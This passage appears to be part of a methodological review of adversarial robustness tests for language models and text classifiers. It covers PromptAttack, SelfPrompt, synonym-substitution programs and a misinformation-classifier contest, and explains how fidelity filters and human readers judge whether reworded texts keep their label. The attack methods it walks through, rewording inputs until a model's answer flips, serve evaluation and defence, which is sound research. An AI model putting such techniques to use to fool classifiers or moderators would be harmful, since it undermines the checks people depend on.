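|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, nine candidates | 59.90% | 42.54% |
| GPT-3.5, nine candidates with examples | 59.15% | 48.34% |
| GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE++ | 39.23% | 6.64% |
| Llama2-7B, nine candidates | 71.73% | 50.82% |
| Llama2-7B, nine candidates with examples | 72.63% | 40.08% |
| Llama2-13B, nine candidates | 82.31% | 63.20% |
| Llama2-13B, nine candidates with examples | 83.17% | 61.80% |

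On film reviews, the filter reduced the success rate of the nine-candidate version against GPT-3.5 from 89.20% to 56.00%, so more than a third of the apparent successes came from texts that failed even the filter's modest standard. Xu and colleagues call the unfiltered rates meaningless because an attack is supposed to preserve meaning. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the filtered rates if many accepted texts have changed label.

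PromptAttack's main claim is that it finds more errors than the older test sets. With examples, it changed 48% of GPT-3.5's correct answers, compared with 26% for AdvGLUE and 7% for AdvGLUE++. But the three sets of texts were filtered differently. AdvGLUE was not filtered again, on the grounds that its texts had already been carefully filtered. AdvGLUE++ was subject to the 15% word limit but no BERTScore threshold, so the word limit alone caused the steep fall in its rate. PromptAttack's paraphrases, by contrast, were allowed to change every word.

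PromptAttack also had nine attempts at each text. Averaged over all the test sets, a single instruction without examples changed about 10% of GPT-3.5's correct answers, while the best of nine attempts changed 43%. Searching for failures is legitimate, but the 43% measures how often at least one of nine edits succeeds. AdvGLUE had no extra attempts against GPT-3.5 because its texts were written to fool older models.

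Some of these changes may be random. The main experiments left most of GPT-3.5's settings at their defaults, under which its answers can vary from run to run. If a model gives a wrong answer on 2% of runs, the chance of at least one wrong answer in nine runs is about 17%. Classifying each unchanged text nine times would have shown how much of the success rate came from this random variation.

Another result for film reviews suggests that many accepted texts had changed their label. Xu and colleagues tested other classifiers on the texts that GPT-3.5 had written. The success rate was 75% against GPT-3.5 itself, 87% to 90% against the two Llama models, and 74% to 78% against four smaller classifiers trained on film reviews. Two of those four had extra training to resist attacks, which barely helped. On the other test sets, the rates for the smaller classifiers were only 19% to 33%. One would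 expect this agreement on film reviews if many of them really had become positive, though very different models may also share a weakness, and each was tested on up to nine texts per review.

Second, asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised the success rate on film reviews from 77% to 86%. If the model had been making careless mistakes, more careful reading should have reduced them. The result fits the idea that some of the changed answers were right, but it is weak evidence because GPT-3.5's reasoning was often poor.

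### How poor rewriting can look like robustness

When the filter rejects a new text, PromptAttack puts the original back. The success rate includes only originals that the model classified correctly, so each rejected text counts as a failed attack. For a single edit per text:

success rate = (share of new texts accepted) × (share of accepted texts that the model gets wrong)

Suppose two models each classify 100 reviews correctly and then reword them. The filter accepts 90 of the first model's texts, and the model gets 45 of them wrong, so the success rate is 45% of the original 100 reviews. The filter accepts only 30 of the second model's texts, and the model gets 24 wrong, so the success rate is 24%. The second model failed on 80% of the texts it was tested on, compared with 50% for the first, but its lower success rate makes it look more robust.

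Llama2-7B, the smallest model in the study, had a similar problem. When the request included worked examples, which used an arrow to separate each original from its edited version, Llama2-7B copied the format. Given "too much of the humor falls flat", it returned the same sentence, an arrow, and then "too much of the humor resonates deeply" with a username. The second half reverses the complaint, so the text contradicts itself. Xu and colleagues report that the filter easily caught such outputs, which they say is why examples lowered the success rate against Llama2-7B.

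The filter reversed the robustness ranking of two models. Without it, the version with examples succeeded against 73% of Llama2-7B's correct answers and 59% of GPT-3.5's, so GPT-3.5 looked more robust. With it, the rates were 40% and 48%, so Llama2-7B did. Xu and colleagues still conclude that GPT-3.5 is more robust, and they are probably right, but the evidence comes from their other experiments. Llama2-7B misclassified 65% of the texts that GPT-3.5 had written, while GPT-3.5 misclassified 48%.

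A report could avoid most of this confusion by giving the acceptance rate and the error rate on accepted texts separately. Xu and colleagues report neither, and their averages hide large differences between classification instructions. On one inference set, the nine-candidate version succeeded against an average of 46% of Llama2-7B's correct answers, but the rate was about 5% with one type of instruction and 88% with another.

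### SelfPrompt and the problem of comparing models

If each model writes its own test, a difference in scores may come from the tests rather than the models. Pei and colleagues designed SelfPrompt with this problem in mind. They argue that a filter can make the texts from different models similar enough in quality for a fair comparison.

SelfPrompt starts from databases of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Alan Turing", "field of work" and "logic". One database covers general knowledge, and the others cover medicine and biology. The program leaves about a third of the facts unchanged, replaces the subject or object in another third, and replaces the relation in the rest. A template or the tested model then turns each fact into a sentence. The tested model classifies the sentence as true, wrong about the subject or object, or wrong about the relation.

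Next, the model rewords the sentence under instructions to keep the meaning but change the class, as in PromptAttack. These instructions conflict even more clearly here, because any sentence that means the same as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic" must be true if the original is true.

The filter requires a minimum fluency, based on perplexity, and a minimum similarity between embeddings. Pei and colleagues chose both thresholds after looking at the distribution of scores for 500 texts per round. They found that similarity depended mostly on which model had written the text. A threshold removes the worst texts, but the rest can still differ in fluency and fidelity from model to model. Even if they didn't, they might differ in difficulty.

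SelfPrompt drops a rejected text instead of putting the original back, as PromptAttack does, so a model can't raise its score by writing badly. This creates a smaller problem, because a model that can acceptably reword only simple sentences will be tested mostly on those.

The final score makes comparison harder still. If *o* is the model's accuracy on the original sentences and *a* is its accuracy on the reworded ones, the score is:

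*R* = sin(π/2 × *a* × (1 − *o*^1.7 / 1.7))

The formula raises the score for high accuracy after rewording and lowers it for high accuracy before, because a large drop suggests a fragile model. But the penalty applies even when accuracy doesn't drop. A model that classifies every sentence correctly before and after rewording scores 0.60, while one that gets 60% right both times scores 0.65, so users can't rely on the score to decide which model to trust.

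GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the larger GPT-4o in every condition, and Pei and colleagues suggest this may be due to its later release. In one condition with general facts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58% to 43% after rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 60% to 61%. But each model was tested on sentences it had reworded itself, so GPT-4o may have been less robust, written harder sentences, or changed the correct class more often. Testing each model on the other's sentences would help to separate the first explanation from the other two. Pei and colleagues didn't do this, and they report no human check of the texts.

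Research on benchmarks that models write for ordinary testing points to another bias, in which a model's own benchmark favors it. *Silencer* (2025) calls this "self-bias", a term usually used for a model that prefers its own answers when judging, and finds that it has several causes. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) worked mainly on translation and found the bias strong enough for each model to rank itself first. One cause was that the models also graded the answers, which PromptAttack avoids by using fixed labels. The other was that each model wrote texts in its own style, even when told to vary them, and then did well on them. In PromptAttack and SelfPrompt, the request for a different class works against this bias, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

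A fairer design would pool the texts from all the models, apply one filter, and test every model on the whole pool. A grid could show the results, with a row for each model that wrote texts and a column for each model tested. If one model does worse than another in every row, the difference is unlikely to come from which model wrote the test.

### Is self-generation cheap, adaptive and fresh?

The case for letting a model write its own tests rests on three advantages: low cost, adaptation to the model, and new texts.

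Xu and colleagues estimate that PromptAttack takes 2 seconds per text, compared with 50 for AdvGLUE and 330 for AdvGLUE++. Testers also don't need their own graphics card, because the model runs on the provider's computers. But the time estimate leaves out how long people would need to check the texts. People already did some of this checking when they filtered AdvGLUE, so the comparison favours PromptAttack.

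The evidence for adaptation is weaker. Xu and colleagues attribute PromptAttack's strength partly to its adaptation to the tested model, which suggests that a model can, to some extent, target its own weaknesses. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested a related ability by asking models to alter inputs so that their own answers would change. The models sometimes struggled to write such texts, and when they did produce them, their answers often didn't change as they had predicted. This task should be easier than PromptAttack's, because the new text can differ in meaning from the original.

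PromptAttack's own results allow a more direct test. Texts that Llama2-7B had written changed 38% of GPT-3.5's correct answers. Texts that GPT-3.5 had written about itself, using the same version of the method, changed 43%. So most of the effect didn't depend on the model writing its own test. In the other direction, Llama2-7B did worse on GPT-3.5's texts than on its own, which suggests that the writer's skill matters more than self-knowledge. (The figures for Llama2-13B are no help here. Its reported results on Llama2-7B's texts match those on its own texts to two decimal places on all six test sets, so one set is probably a copying error.)

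PromptAttack adapts only by choosing among nine candidates based on the model's answers. This selection method works with texts from any writer and, like any search for changed answers, favours candidates whose correct label has changed.

New texts are useful because a model may have seen a published test during training. PromptAttack's texts are only partly new. Its source texts come from GLUE, a public collection from 2018, so a model may have learned the original sentences and their labels. Xu and colleagues also released the texts that GPT-3.5 produced, so anyone who reuses them is again using a fixed test set. SelfPrompt can have the model write the source sentences too, although the facts come from existing databases. Even a completely new test may cover a narrow range of language if the model tends to write in one style, as in the translation study.

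### What happened with newer models

The 2023 success rates on GPT-3.5 and Llama2 don't describe current models, which are several generations newer. In 2025, Sultana and colleagues repeated PromptAttack's strongest version on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, without either part of the filter. Across five datasets, the attack changed 0% to 1.15% of the correct answers. Most of the datasets had about 100 texts, so 1% is about one text.

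The replacement rule can't explain this result, because no filter put the originals back. Few rewrites changed the correct label and led the model to change its answer to match, since every such case would have counted as a success. Newer models probably cope better with small edits, as the results on padded questions in the study by Romanou and colleagues also suggested.

But Sultana and colleagues used different tasks (spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news) and chose texts that the models classified accurately, including comments labelled as severely toxic. A few typos or a paraphrase are less likely to change the answer on a clear case than on a mixed film review. The result therefore doesn't show how well PromptAttack would work against GPT-4o on the original sentiment task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

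Sultana and colleagues also tested two methods of their own, in which a model repeatedly revises a text after learning whether the last version changed the answer. These methods changed 25% to 97% of GPT-4o's correct answers, depending on the method and dataset. A language model checked that each new text was similar enough to the original. The researchers read some of the texts and found that many were milder than the originals. A classifier may be right to stop labelling a comment toxic if the rewrite removed the abuse. They also found that the checker had given high scores to some texts that kept only fragments of the source or added invented details.

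## What human readers found in perturbed test sets

Sultana and colleagues read some of their rewrites themselves, but other teams have had people check many more perturbed texts. Most of these texts came from older programs that replace words or characters, and nearly all had already changed a model's answer. Readers accepted from 7% to 99% of the texts as faithful, depending on the program and the question.

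### Two synonym programs under stricter limits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two programs that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is the program that turned "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances". GeneticAttack tries many combinations of replacements and repeatedly recombines the most promising ones.

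The researchers took 100 successful rewordings for each combination of program and dataset, and paid ten online workers to judge each one. The workers saw the original and reworded texts side by side, with differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose. In one of TextFooler's failures, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, a reasonable reading of the new text.

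Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the two texts, and added a grammar checker. They chose both similarity thresholds using further ratings by workers. The table shows the average meaning rating and the attack success rate before and after these changes. Workers didn't rate the inference texts.

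| Texts | Meaning before | Meaning after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference, first set | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference, second set | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Not all of the fall from 87% to 11% on film-review sentences can be counted as false alarms, because strict limits also reject harmless rewordings. The 0.9 limit caused most of the fall, and without it the success rate on these sentences rises back to 53%. Workers had set that limit by judging pairs of words out of context, and two words that aren't interchangeable in general may still be interchangeable in a particular review. The workers also often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

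The limits also affected which program looked stronger. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but its limits were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose ones.

Some of the successes that remained are clearly model errors. In one, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive.

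### How many of the synonyms are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of such failures in the replacement words. They used WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense, rather than human readers.

PWWS, a program that takes its synonyms from WordNet, replaced about 26,600 words in 4,140 news texts. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. Programs that find candidates with embeddings or a language model did worse. On average, fewer than one of their 30 candidates for a word was a synonym in the right sense.

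These figures don't mean that 80% of the texts were invalid. An automatic tool decided which sense each word had, and it can be wrong. More importantly, the classifier sorted news by topic, and a sports report with a wrong-sense synonym can read strangely but will usually still be about sport.

Chiang and Lee also found a weakness in the stricter version of TextFooler. It often changes only a word's ending, as in "films", because forms of the same word have very similar embeddings. The grammar checker is meant to catch the resulting errors, but when the researchers put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each correct news text, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

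### Asking readers for the label

Asking readers for the label is a more direct way to validate a classifier test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* to build AdvGLUE, the test set from which PromptAttack later took its thresholds. They applied 14 methods of altering texts to five tasks, including sentiment and inference. Automatic filters removed texts that had too many changed words or didn't fool all three of the models used to create them. At least four of five annotators had to give a text its original label, and only about 10% of the generated texts met this standard.

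Wang and colleagues describe the other 90% as texts whose meaning changed or that misled the annotators too. This group includes both texts whose label changed and texts that were merely hard to label. The four-out-of-five rule also rejects some good texts. If each annotator labels an unchanged text correctly 89% of the time, independently of the others, about 10% of unchanged texts will fail the rule. Ordinary disagreement therefore probably explains only a small part of the 90%, though its share would be larger on harder tasks.

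The reviewed texts are much better evidence of model errors than the raw ones. But they can't show how often models fail on ordinary rewordings, because the filters selected texts that fool models. ELECTRA, a language model that was not used to create the texts, averaged 93 on the original tasks and 42 on AdvGLUE.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, collected 1.5 million successful rewordings from twelve programs, mainly so that others could train detectors to recognize which program had altered a text. Workers read 5,581 of them, one at a time and without the originals. Five workers rated each text from 1 to 5 for how positive or how toxic it was. A label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. (One dataset also had neutral texts, which needed a median of exactly 3.)

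The labels were still correct for 81% of the texts from all three sets of abusive comments, but for only 48% to 52% of the texts from the three sentiment sets. An abusive comment may contain several insults, so it can stay abusive after a program disguises one of them. By contrast, one program changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which reverses the only opinion in the sentence.

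The sentiment figures probably overstate how many labels were lost. If the median rating for a positive or negative review was exactly 3, the label counted as lost, even though the workers hadn't chosen the opposite one. The rates also varied surprisingly little between programs, from 61% to 74%. Several of the programs only misspell words or swap characters, which should rarely change an opinion, so they should have scored much higher than the rest. Some of the loss may come from noisy ratings or from texts that were unclear to begin with. A rate for unchanged texts would have helped to settle this, but the main results don't give one.

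In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) did include unchanged texts. In the first part of the study, 378 people each labelled ten short film and business reviews as positive or negative. Five were originals and five had each been reworded by one of nine word-replacement programs, and nobody saw two versions of the same review. The participants labelled 88.8% of the originals correctly, but only 71.9% of the reworded reviews.

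The 28% of reworded reviews that people labelled "wrongly" is often the figure to remember from this study, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals. A rough correction is possible. Suppose that a share *q* of the reworded reviews really changed label, and that people read reworded reviews as accurately as originals. Then:

0.719 = 0.888 × (1 − *q*) + 0.112 × *q*

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.22, so rewording would have changed the label of about one review in five. The true share may be lower, because clumsy rewording also makes a review harder to read.

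For TextFooler and three other programs, people were correct on 84% to 88% of the reworded reviews, not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, they were correct on only 55%, barely better than guessing. Yet CLARE's texts were among the clearest, and people said they contained the fewest new grammar errors, since a word can fit the sentence and still reverse the opinion.

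The participants also thought that a computer had altered 60% of the reworded reviews, compared with 21% of the originals. Their suspicion matters to someone trying to get a message past human moderators, but it doesn't make a test pair invalid.

### A contest in which the automatic scores misled

The largest gap between automatic scores and human judgment comes from a 2024 contest on misinformation classifiers. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams altered texts to change the classifiers' answers while keeping the meaning. In the fact-checking task, a classifier labels a claim as supported or refuted by accompanying evidence from Wikipedia.

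The contest used BLEURT, a model trained to predict how similar people would find two texts, to score how well each altered text preserved the original's meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. The organizers then drew 100 successful fact-checking examples from each team. An organizer and a contestant compared each altered text with its original and decided whether it preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements.

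| Team | Main changes | Average BLEURT score | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike characters, split words | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | replaced words | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | replaced, inserted and merged words | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | replaced and removed words | 0.84 | 7% |

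OpenFact won the contest on its overall automatic score, which rewards similarity to the original text, changing the classifier's answer, and altering few characters. Its similarity score for these texts was 0.82, but people found that only 11% of the sample had kept its meaning. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because 0.82 is an average similarity and not the share of texts that are faithful. The order of the teams is more informative, since TextTrojaners scored higher than MMU_NLP on similarity, but people accepted 7% of its texts and 96% of MMU_NLP's.

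*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024), the winning team's account, suggests two reasons for the gap. BLEURT may be less sensitive than people to small changes, and the contest's program averages BLEURT's scores over sentences, whereas people judged each text as a whole. The same averaging problem affects BERTScore.

For fact-checking, the second reason is probably only part of the explanation. The scoring program splits fact-checking texts into just two parts, the evidence and the claim, according to *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced it. Averaging can still hide much of a change. If the evidence is unchanged and scores 1, a claim that scores 0.64 gives an average of 0.82. But averaging two parts at most halves the drop, so BLEURT's limited sensitivity probably matters too. It matters most when the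 edit is in the evidence, because BLEURT then compares several sentences at once and one wrong date is a small part of the text.

The human readers, by contrast, were told to count a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning. This rule is strict, but it suits fact-checking, where a single date can decide the answer.

Lewoniewski and colleagues also read some of their own altered texts. About half contained new false information, such as calling an athlete a "professional maid", and about a quarter reversed a statement. For example, "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". If the evidence describes the soundtrack, it refutes the first claim and supports the second. A classifier that changes its answer from "refuted" to "supported" is therefore right both times, but the change still counts as a successful attack in the contest.

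The team points out that its examples averaged six sentences, so most of each text kept its meaning even when one sentence didn't. But this doesn't help if the sentence that changed meaning is the claim the classifier has to check.

Selecting only the best-scoring texts would not have solved the problem. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* reports a manual check of the 20 highest-scoring texts in each of four tasks, all produced by one program. The meaning had changed greatly in 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts and 8 of the 20 social media threads. The score combines BLEURT with character similarity, so these texts had scored as very close to their originals on both measures.

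The first two human judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The published data, CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* (2024), contain 680 pairs, but the organizers' paper describes 600. The overall share of pairs that kept their meaning is nearly the same in both, at 47% and 48%. Neither problem could plausibly explain the difference between 7% and 99%.

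### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation comes from differences in how the programs change the text. Replacing a letter with a look-alike preserves a sentence's meaning, while replacing a word often doesn't. But results also vary for a single program, such as TextFooler. Jin and colleagues found that people's labels for film reviews altered by TextFooler matched their labels for the originals 92% of the time, and in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues people labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly. Yet workers in the study by Morris and colleagues were, on average, unsure whether TextFooler's texts kept their meaning.

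These results are compatible because the readers answered different questions. A review can lose a detail or change its tone and still be negative, and similarity is an even easier test to pass. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if one contradicts the other. A high similarity rating from people can therefore have the same flaw as a high score from an embedding model.

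It also matters whether readers see the original. Readers who see only the reworded text label what is there, as the model does, but can't tell whether an odd label comes from the rewording or was already doubtful. Those who see both texts will notice a changed date or a missing "not", but the original may also help them make sense of a garbled sentence that would be baffling on its own.

Finally, checking only the texts on which a model changed its answer overstates how often a program changes the correct label. Suppose a program rewords 1,000 texts and changes the correct label of 100. The model changes its answer on 90 of those 100, as it should, and on 45 of the other 900. Readers who check only these 135 texts will find that the correct label changed in two-thirds of them, although it changed in only a tenth of all the reworded texts.

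The effect grows as models improve. If a better model changes its answer on only 9 of the 900 valid texts, readers see 99 texts, of which 90 (91%) are invalid. The program is the same, but the model makes fewer real errors. A low validity rate among successful attacks therefore doesn't show that the whole test set has a low rate, and rates from tests of different models aren't directly comparable.

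### When the meaning changes but the label doesn't

A classifier test arguably needs only the label to survive. Asthana and colleagues distinguish this from preserving the full meaning, and note that studies of full meaning often find much lower rates. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results support the distinction for sentiment. When people compared reworded reviews with their originals, they gave three of the programs almost the same score for preserving meaning, about 2.1 out of 4, but the share of correct labels for those programs ranged from 71% to 87%. A tester who discarded all three for changing the meaning would lose many valid pairs.

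The reply also applies to the contest, though less strongly. OpenFact's 11% is the share of texts that kept their meaning, and some of the other 89% may still have kept their label. For example, adding a wrong birthplace to the evidence about an actor doesn't change the answer to a claim about the actor's films. But a fact-checking claim is usually short and specific, so most changes to it affect the answer. The reply is most convincing for labels that depend on the overall meaning of a text, such as abuse. Even for sentiment it needs checking, since only about half of the texts in TCAB kept their label, according to its workers' ratings.

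### Texts written by newer models

Most of these results concern programs from 2018 to 2021, which replaced words without much understanding of the sentence. Current language models write far better English and can follow an instruction to keep the label, so they would probably produce fewer absurdities like the sappy motorbike. The contest offers little evidence on this. The TurQUaz team tried writing altered texts with Llama 3 and Mistral, but its older search method did better on the automatic scores, so the team used that method for its main entry.

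More recent checks have had mixed results. In 2025, Sultana and colleagues found that some texts had been softened. The manual check in *LLMORPH* (2026) found that 0% to 70% of the violations were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. *EST-PRM* had a much more encouraging result, with 99.2% of solutions keeping their final answer, but its edits followed rules designed for mathematics.

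These checks used different tasks and samples, so they don't show whether validity has improved overall. Better fluency isn't enough evidence of better validity, because CLARE's reviews were clear but often mislabelled. In a fairer comparison, an old program and a current model would reword the same texts, and the same readers would label the rewordings, including those that changed no model's answer.

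## How to validate a fidelity filter

A comparison of that kind needs people to label rewordings under fixed rules. The same labels can show whether a fidelity filter works, by measuring how many of the pairs it accepts are valid and how many valid pairs it rejects. A few hundred pairs are often enough for a first answer if the tester samples them sensibly and the labelers don't see information that could bias them before they judge each pair.

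### Deciding what counts as a valid pair

Before anyone reads a pair, the tester should write down the task's instructions, its labels and the relation the correct labels should satisfy, because these determine which pairs are valid. The readers should get the same instructions as the model under test. The tester also needs rules for awkward cases. For example, an unreadable follow-up has no correct label, so it makes sense to count its pair as invalid.

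A definition of "same meaning" that suits one task can be wrong for another. Pinneri and Louizos tested guard models, which check whether a chatbot's replies are safe, and asked their filter whether two texts had the same meaning "regardless of style". But style can affect whether a reply is offensive. One of their examples pairs "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country". A guard model scored the first 0.50 for safety and the second 0.02, which they present as inconsistency. The second sentence is a familiar taunt aimed at immigrants, so the lower score may well be right.

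### Drawing the samples

The tester needs a random sample from each of these groups:

- accepted pairs, to find out what share of the test set is invalid
- rejected pairs, to find out how many valid pairs the filter discards
- accepted pairs that produced a violation, to find out how many violations are real faults

Violations need a separate sample because a random sample of accepted pairs contains few of them. If 8% of accepted pairs produce a violation, a random sample of 200 will include about 16. The sample of violations can't replace the random sample, because invalid pairs are over-represented among violations.

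Cho and colleagues sampled up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, 967 in all, and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Equal sampling covers rare kinds of violation, but it gives a relation with a handful of violations as much weight as one with thousands. Suppose one relation produces 900 violations, of which 50% are real, and another produces 100, of which 90% are real. The average of the two percentages is 70%, but only 54% of all the violations are real. A tester who samples equally should therefore weight each group's percentage by its total number of violations before reporting an overall figure.

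### Labelling first and comparing afterwards

Annotators should first label each follow-up text without seeing the source or the model's answer. An annotator who knows that the source was negative may read a doubtful rewording as negative too, and knowing the model's answer can have a similar effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had people check a language model's verdicts on a form that displayed them, and acknowledges that this pulls people towards those verdicts. Its check for such an effect had only a 35% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

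Cho and colleagues saw the model's answers as well as the texts, with the differences highlighted. This helps diagnose what went wrong, but it makes the 62% figure less independent of the model's behaviour than one from a blind reading would be.

Readers who label texts blind still make mistakes. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people mislabelled 11% of unaltered reviews. If rewording changed the correct label of 5% of texts, and one reader with that error rate labelled each of them, the reader's label would differ from the original for about 15% of the texts, three times the true share. Taking the majority label of three readers helps, but the benefit is limited because a confusing review tends to confuse everyone. Mixing unaltered texts in with the rewordings makes it possible to measure how often readers make mistakes. No reader should see both versions of a text at this stage.

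Next, when the blind label differs from the source's label, readers compare the two texts and decide whether the rewording changed the correct label or the text was just hard to classify. They should also compare some of the pairs whose labels matched, since two wrong labels can match by accident. If the source labels come from an old dataset, readers should check them just as carefully.

Huang and colleagues did something similar when they validated AEON. Two people with experience in language research re-judged 66 texts whose label had apparently changed although the workers thought the meaning was much the same, and another 21 that workers found very difficult or labelled in three different ways.

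### Disagreement and ambiguous texts

At least three people should read each text, and the tester should report how well they agree. Huang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.76 for agreement on labels, which counts as substantial. A much lower value usually means that the instructions are unclear or that many texts have no single correct answer.

The second problem is common in inference tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Everyone agreed on some pairs, while on others the labels split almost evenly three ways. If a source text is that divisive, it makes little sense to ask whether a rewording kept a single correct label.

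Readers therefore need an "ambiguous" option, and the tester has to say how pairs marked ambiguous are handled. Suppose readers find 180 of 200 accepted pairs valid, 10 invalid and 10 ambiguous. The valid share is 90% if ambiguous pairs count as invalid, and about 95% if the tester leaves them out. The tester can easily report both figures. Ambiguous pairs are also worth removing from the test itself, because a changed answer on one is weak evidence of a fault.

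### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are valid, and recall is the share of valid pairs that the filter accepts. The tester can estimate precision directly from the sample of accepted pairs, but estimating recall takes more care because accepted and rejected pairs were sampled separately.

Suppose a filter accepts 8,000 of 10,000 pairs and rejects the other 2,000. Readers look at 200 from each group and find that 95% of the accepted pairs and 60% of the rejected ones are valid. That scales up to 7,600 valid pairs accepted and 1,200 rejected, so recall is 7,600/8,800, or 86%. Adding the two samples without scaling would give 190/310, or 61%, which is far too low because it ignores that the filter accepted four times as many pairs as it rejected.

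Testers should break down both figures by task and transformation. An overall precision of 95% could come from 900 pairs with typos, 99% of them valid, and 100 paraphrases, only 59% of them valid. A tester who knew only the 95% would trust the paraphrase results far too much.

### Setting the threshold on one sample and testing it on another

A tester who uses labelled pairs to choose the filter's threshold must use different pairs to measure how well the filter works. The threshold that does best on one sample does so partly by luck, so the filter will look better on that sample than it does elsewhere. In one experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used 100 labelled pairs to choose a method for combining the votes of several language models and 200 others to evaluate it.

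Huang and colleagues chose AEON's thresholds to balance its two kinds of error, apparently using the same 500 texts they used to measure the improvement. If so, the fall in false alarms from 44% to 26% would probably be somewhat smaller on new texts.

All rewordings of one source should stay in the same half of the split, because otherwise the threshold is tested on near-copies of the texts used to set it. Testing on a second batch from another writer or another day is even better, as the uneven results of Frias's entailment model suggest.

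### Why 95% precision may be too low

A filter with 95% precision sounds good, but most of the violations it lets through may still be false alarms. Let *q* be the share of accepted pairs that are invalid, *r* the model's failure rate on valid pairs, and *s* the rate at which its answer changes on invalid pairs. Then:

observed failure rate = (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for a judge that sometimes errs, and statisticians have long used it for imperfect medical tests. The formula matters here because *s* is usually much larger than *r*. A competent model usually changes its answer when the correct label changes, and rarely does otherwise.

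Take 1,000 accepted pairs with *q* = 5%, *r* = 4% and *s* = 90%. These numbers are invented, but they are not extreme. Of the 950 valid pairs, 4% produce a violation, which makes 38 real faults. Of the 50 invalid pairs, 90% produce one, which makes 45 false alarms. The observed failure rate is 8.3%, about double the true one, and more than half of the violations are no fault of the model. (This counts every violation on an invalid pair as a false alarm. A few might be real errors, if the model got both texts wrong.)

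The table repeats the calculation for better models, with *q* and *s* unchanged. The last column shows the precision the filter would need to keep false alarms to a tenth of all violations.

| Failure rate on valid pairs | Real faults | False alarms | Share of violations that are false | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 38 | 45 | 54% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 45 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 1.9 | 45 | 96% | 99.98% |

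The same filter therefore becomes less adequate as models improve. In fact, *s* should also rise a little, because a better model is more likely to detect that the label has changed.

Cho and colleagues' results don't show this pattern. Their three models had failure rates of 14%, 18% and 21%, but the share of violations that were real was similar for all three. If each model had produced the same number of false alarms, that share should have been clearly lower for the best model. This is a weak test of the formula, though, because the equal sampling gave every relation the same weight, and many of the false alarms came from comparing free-text answers, which depends on how each model phrases them.

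### Recovering the true failure rate

A tester who has estimates of *q* and *s* can rearrange the formula:

*r* = (observed rate − *q* × *s*) / (1 − *q*)

This works poorly when faults are rare, because a small error in *q* then causes a large relative error in *r*. Suppose the true values are those in the first row of the table, and the tester estimates *q* by reading 200 accepted pairs. The estimate could easily fall between 2% and 8%. With an observed rate of 8.3%, an estimate of 2% gives an *r* of 6.6%, and an estimate of 8% gives 1.2%.

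Reading violations is a much better use of the same effort. If *v* is the share of violations that come from valid pairs, then:

*r* = *v* × observed rate / (1 − *q*)

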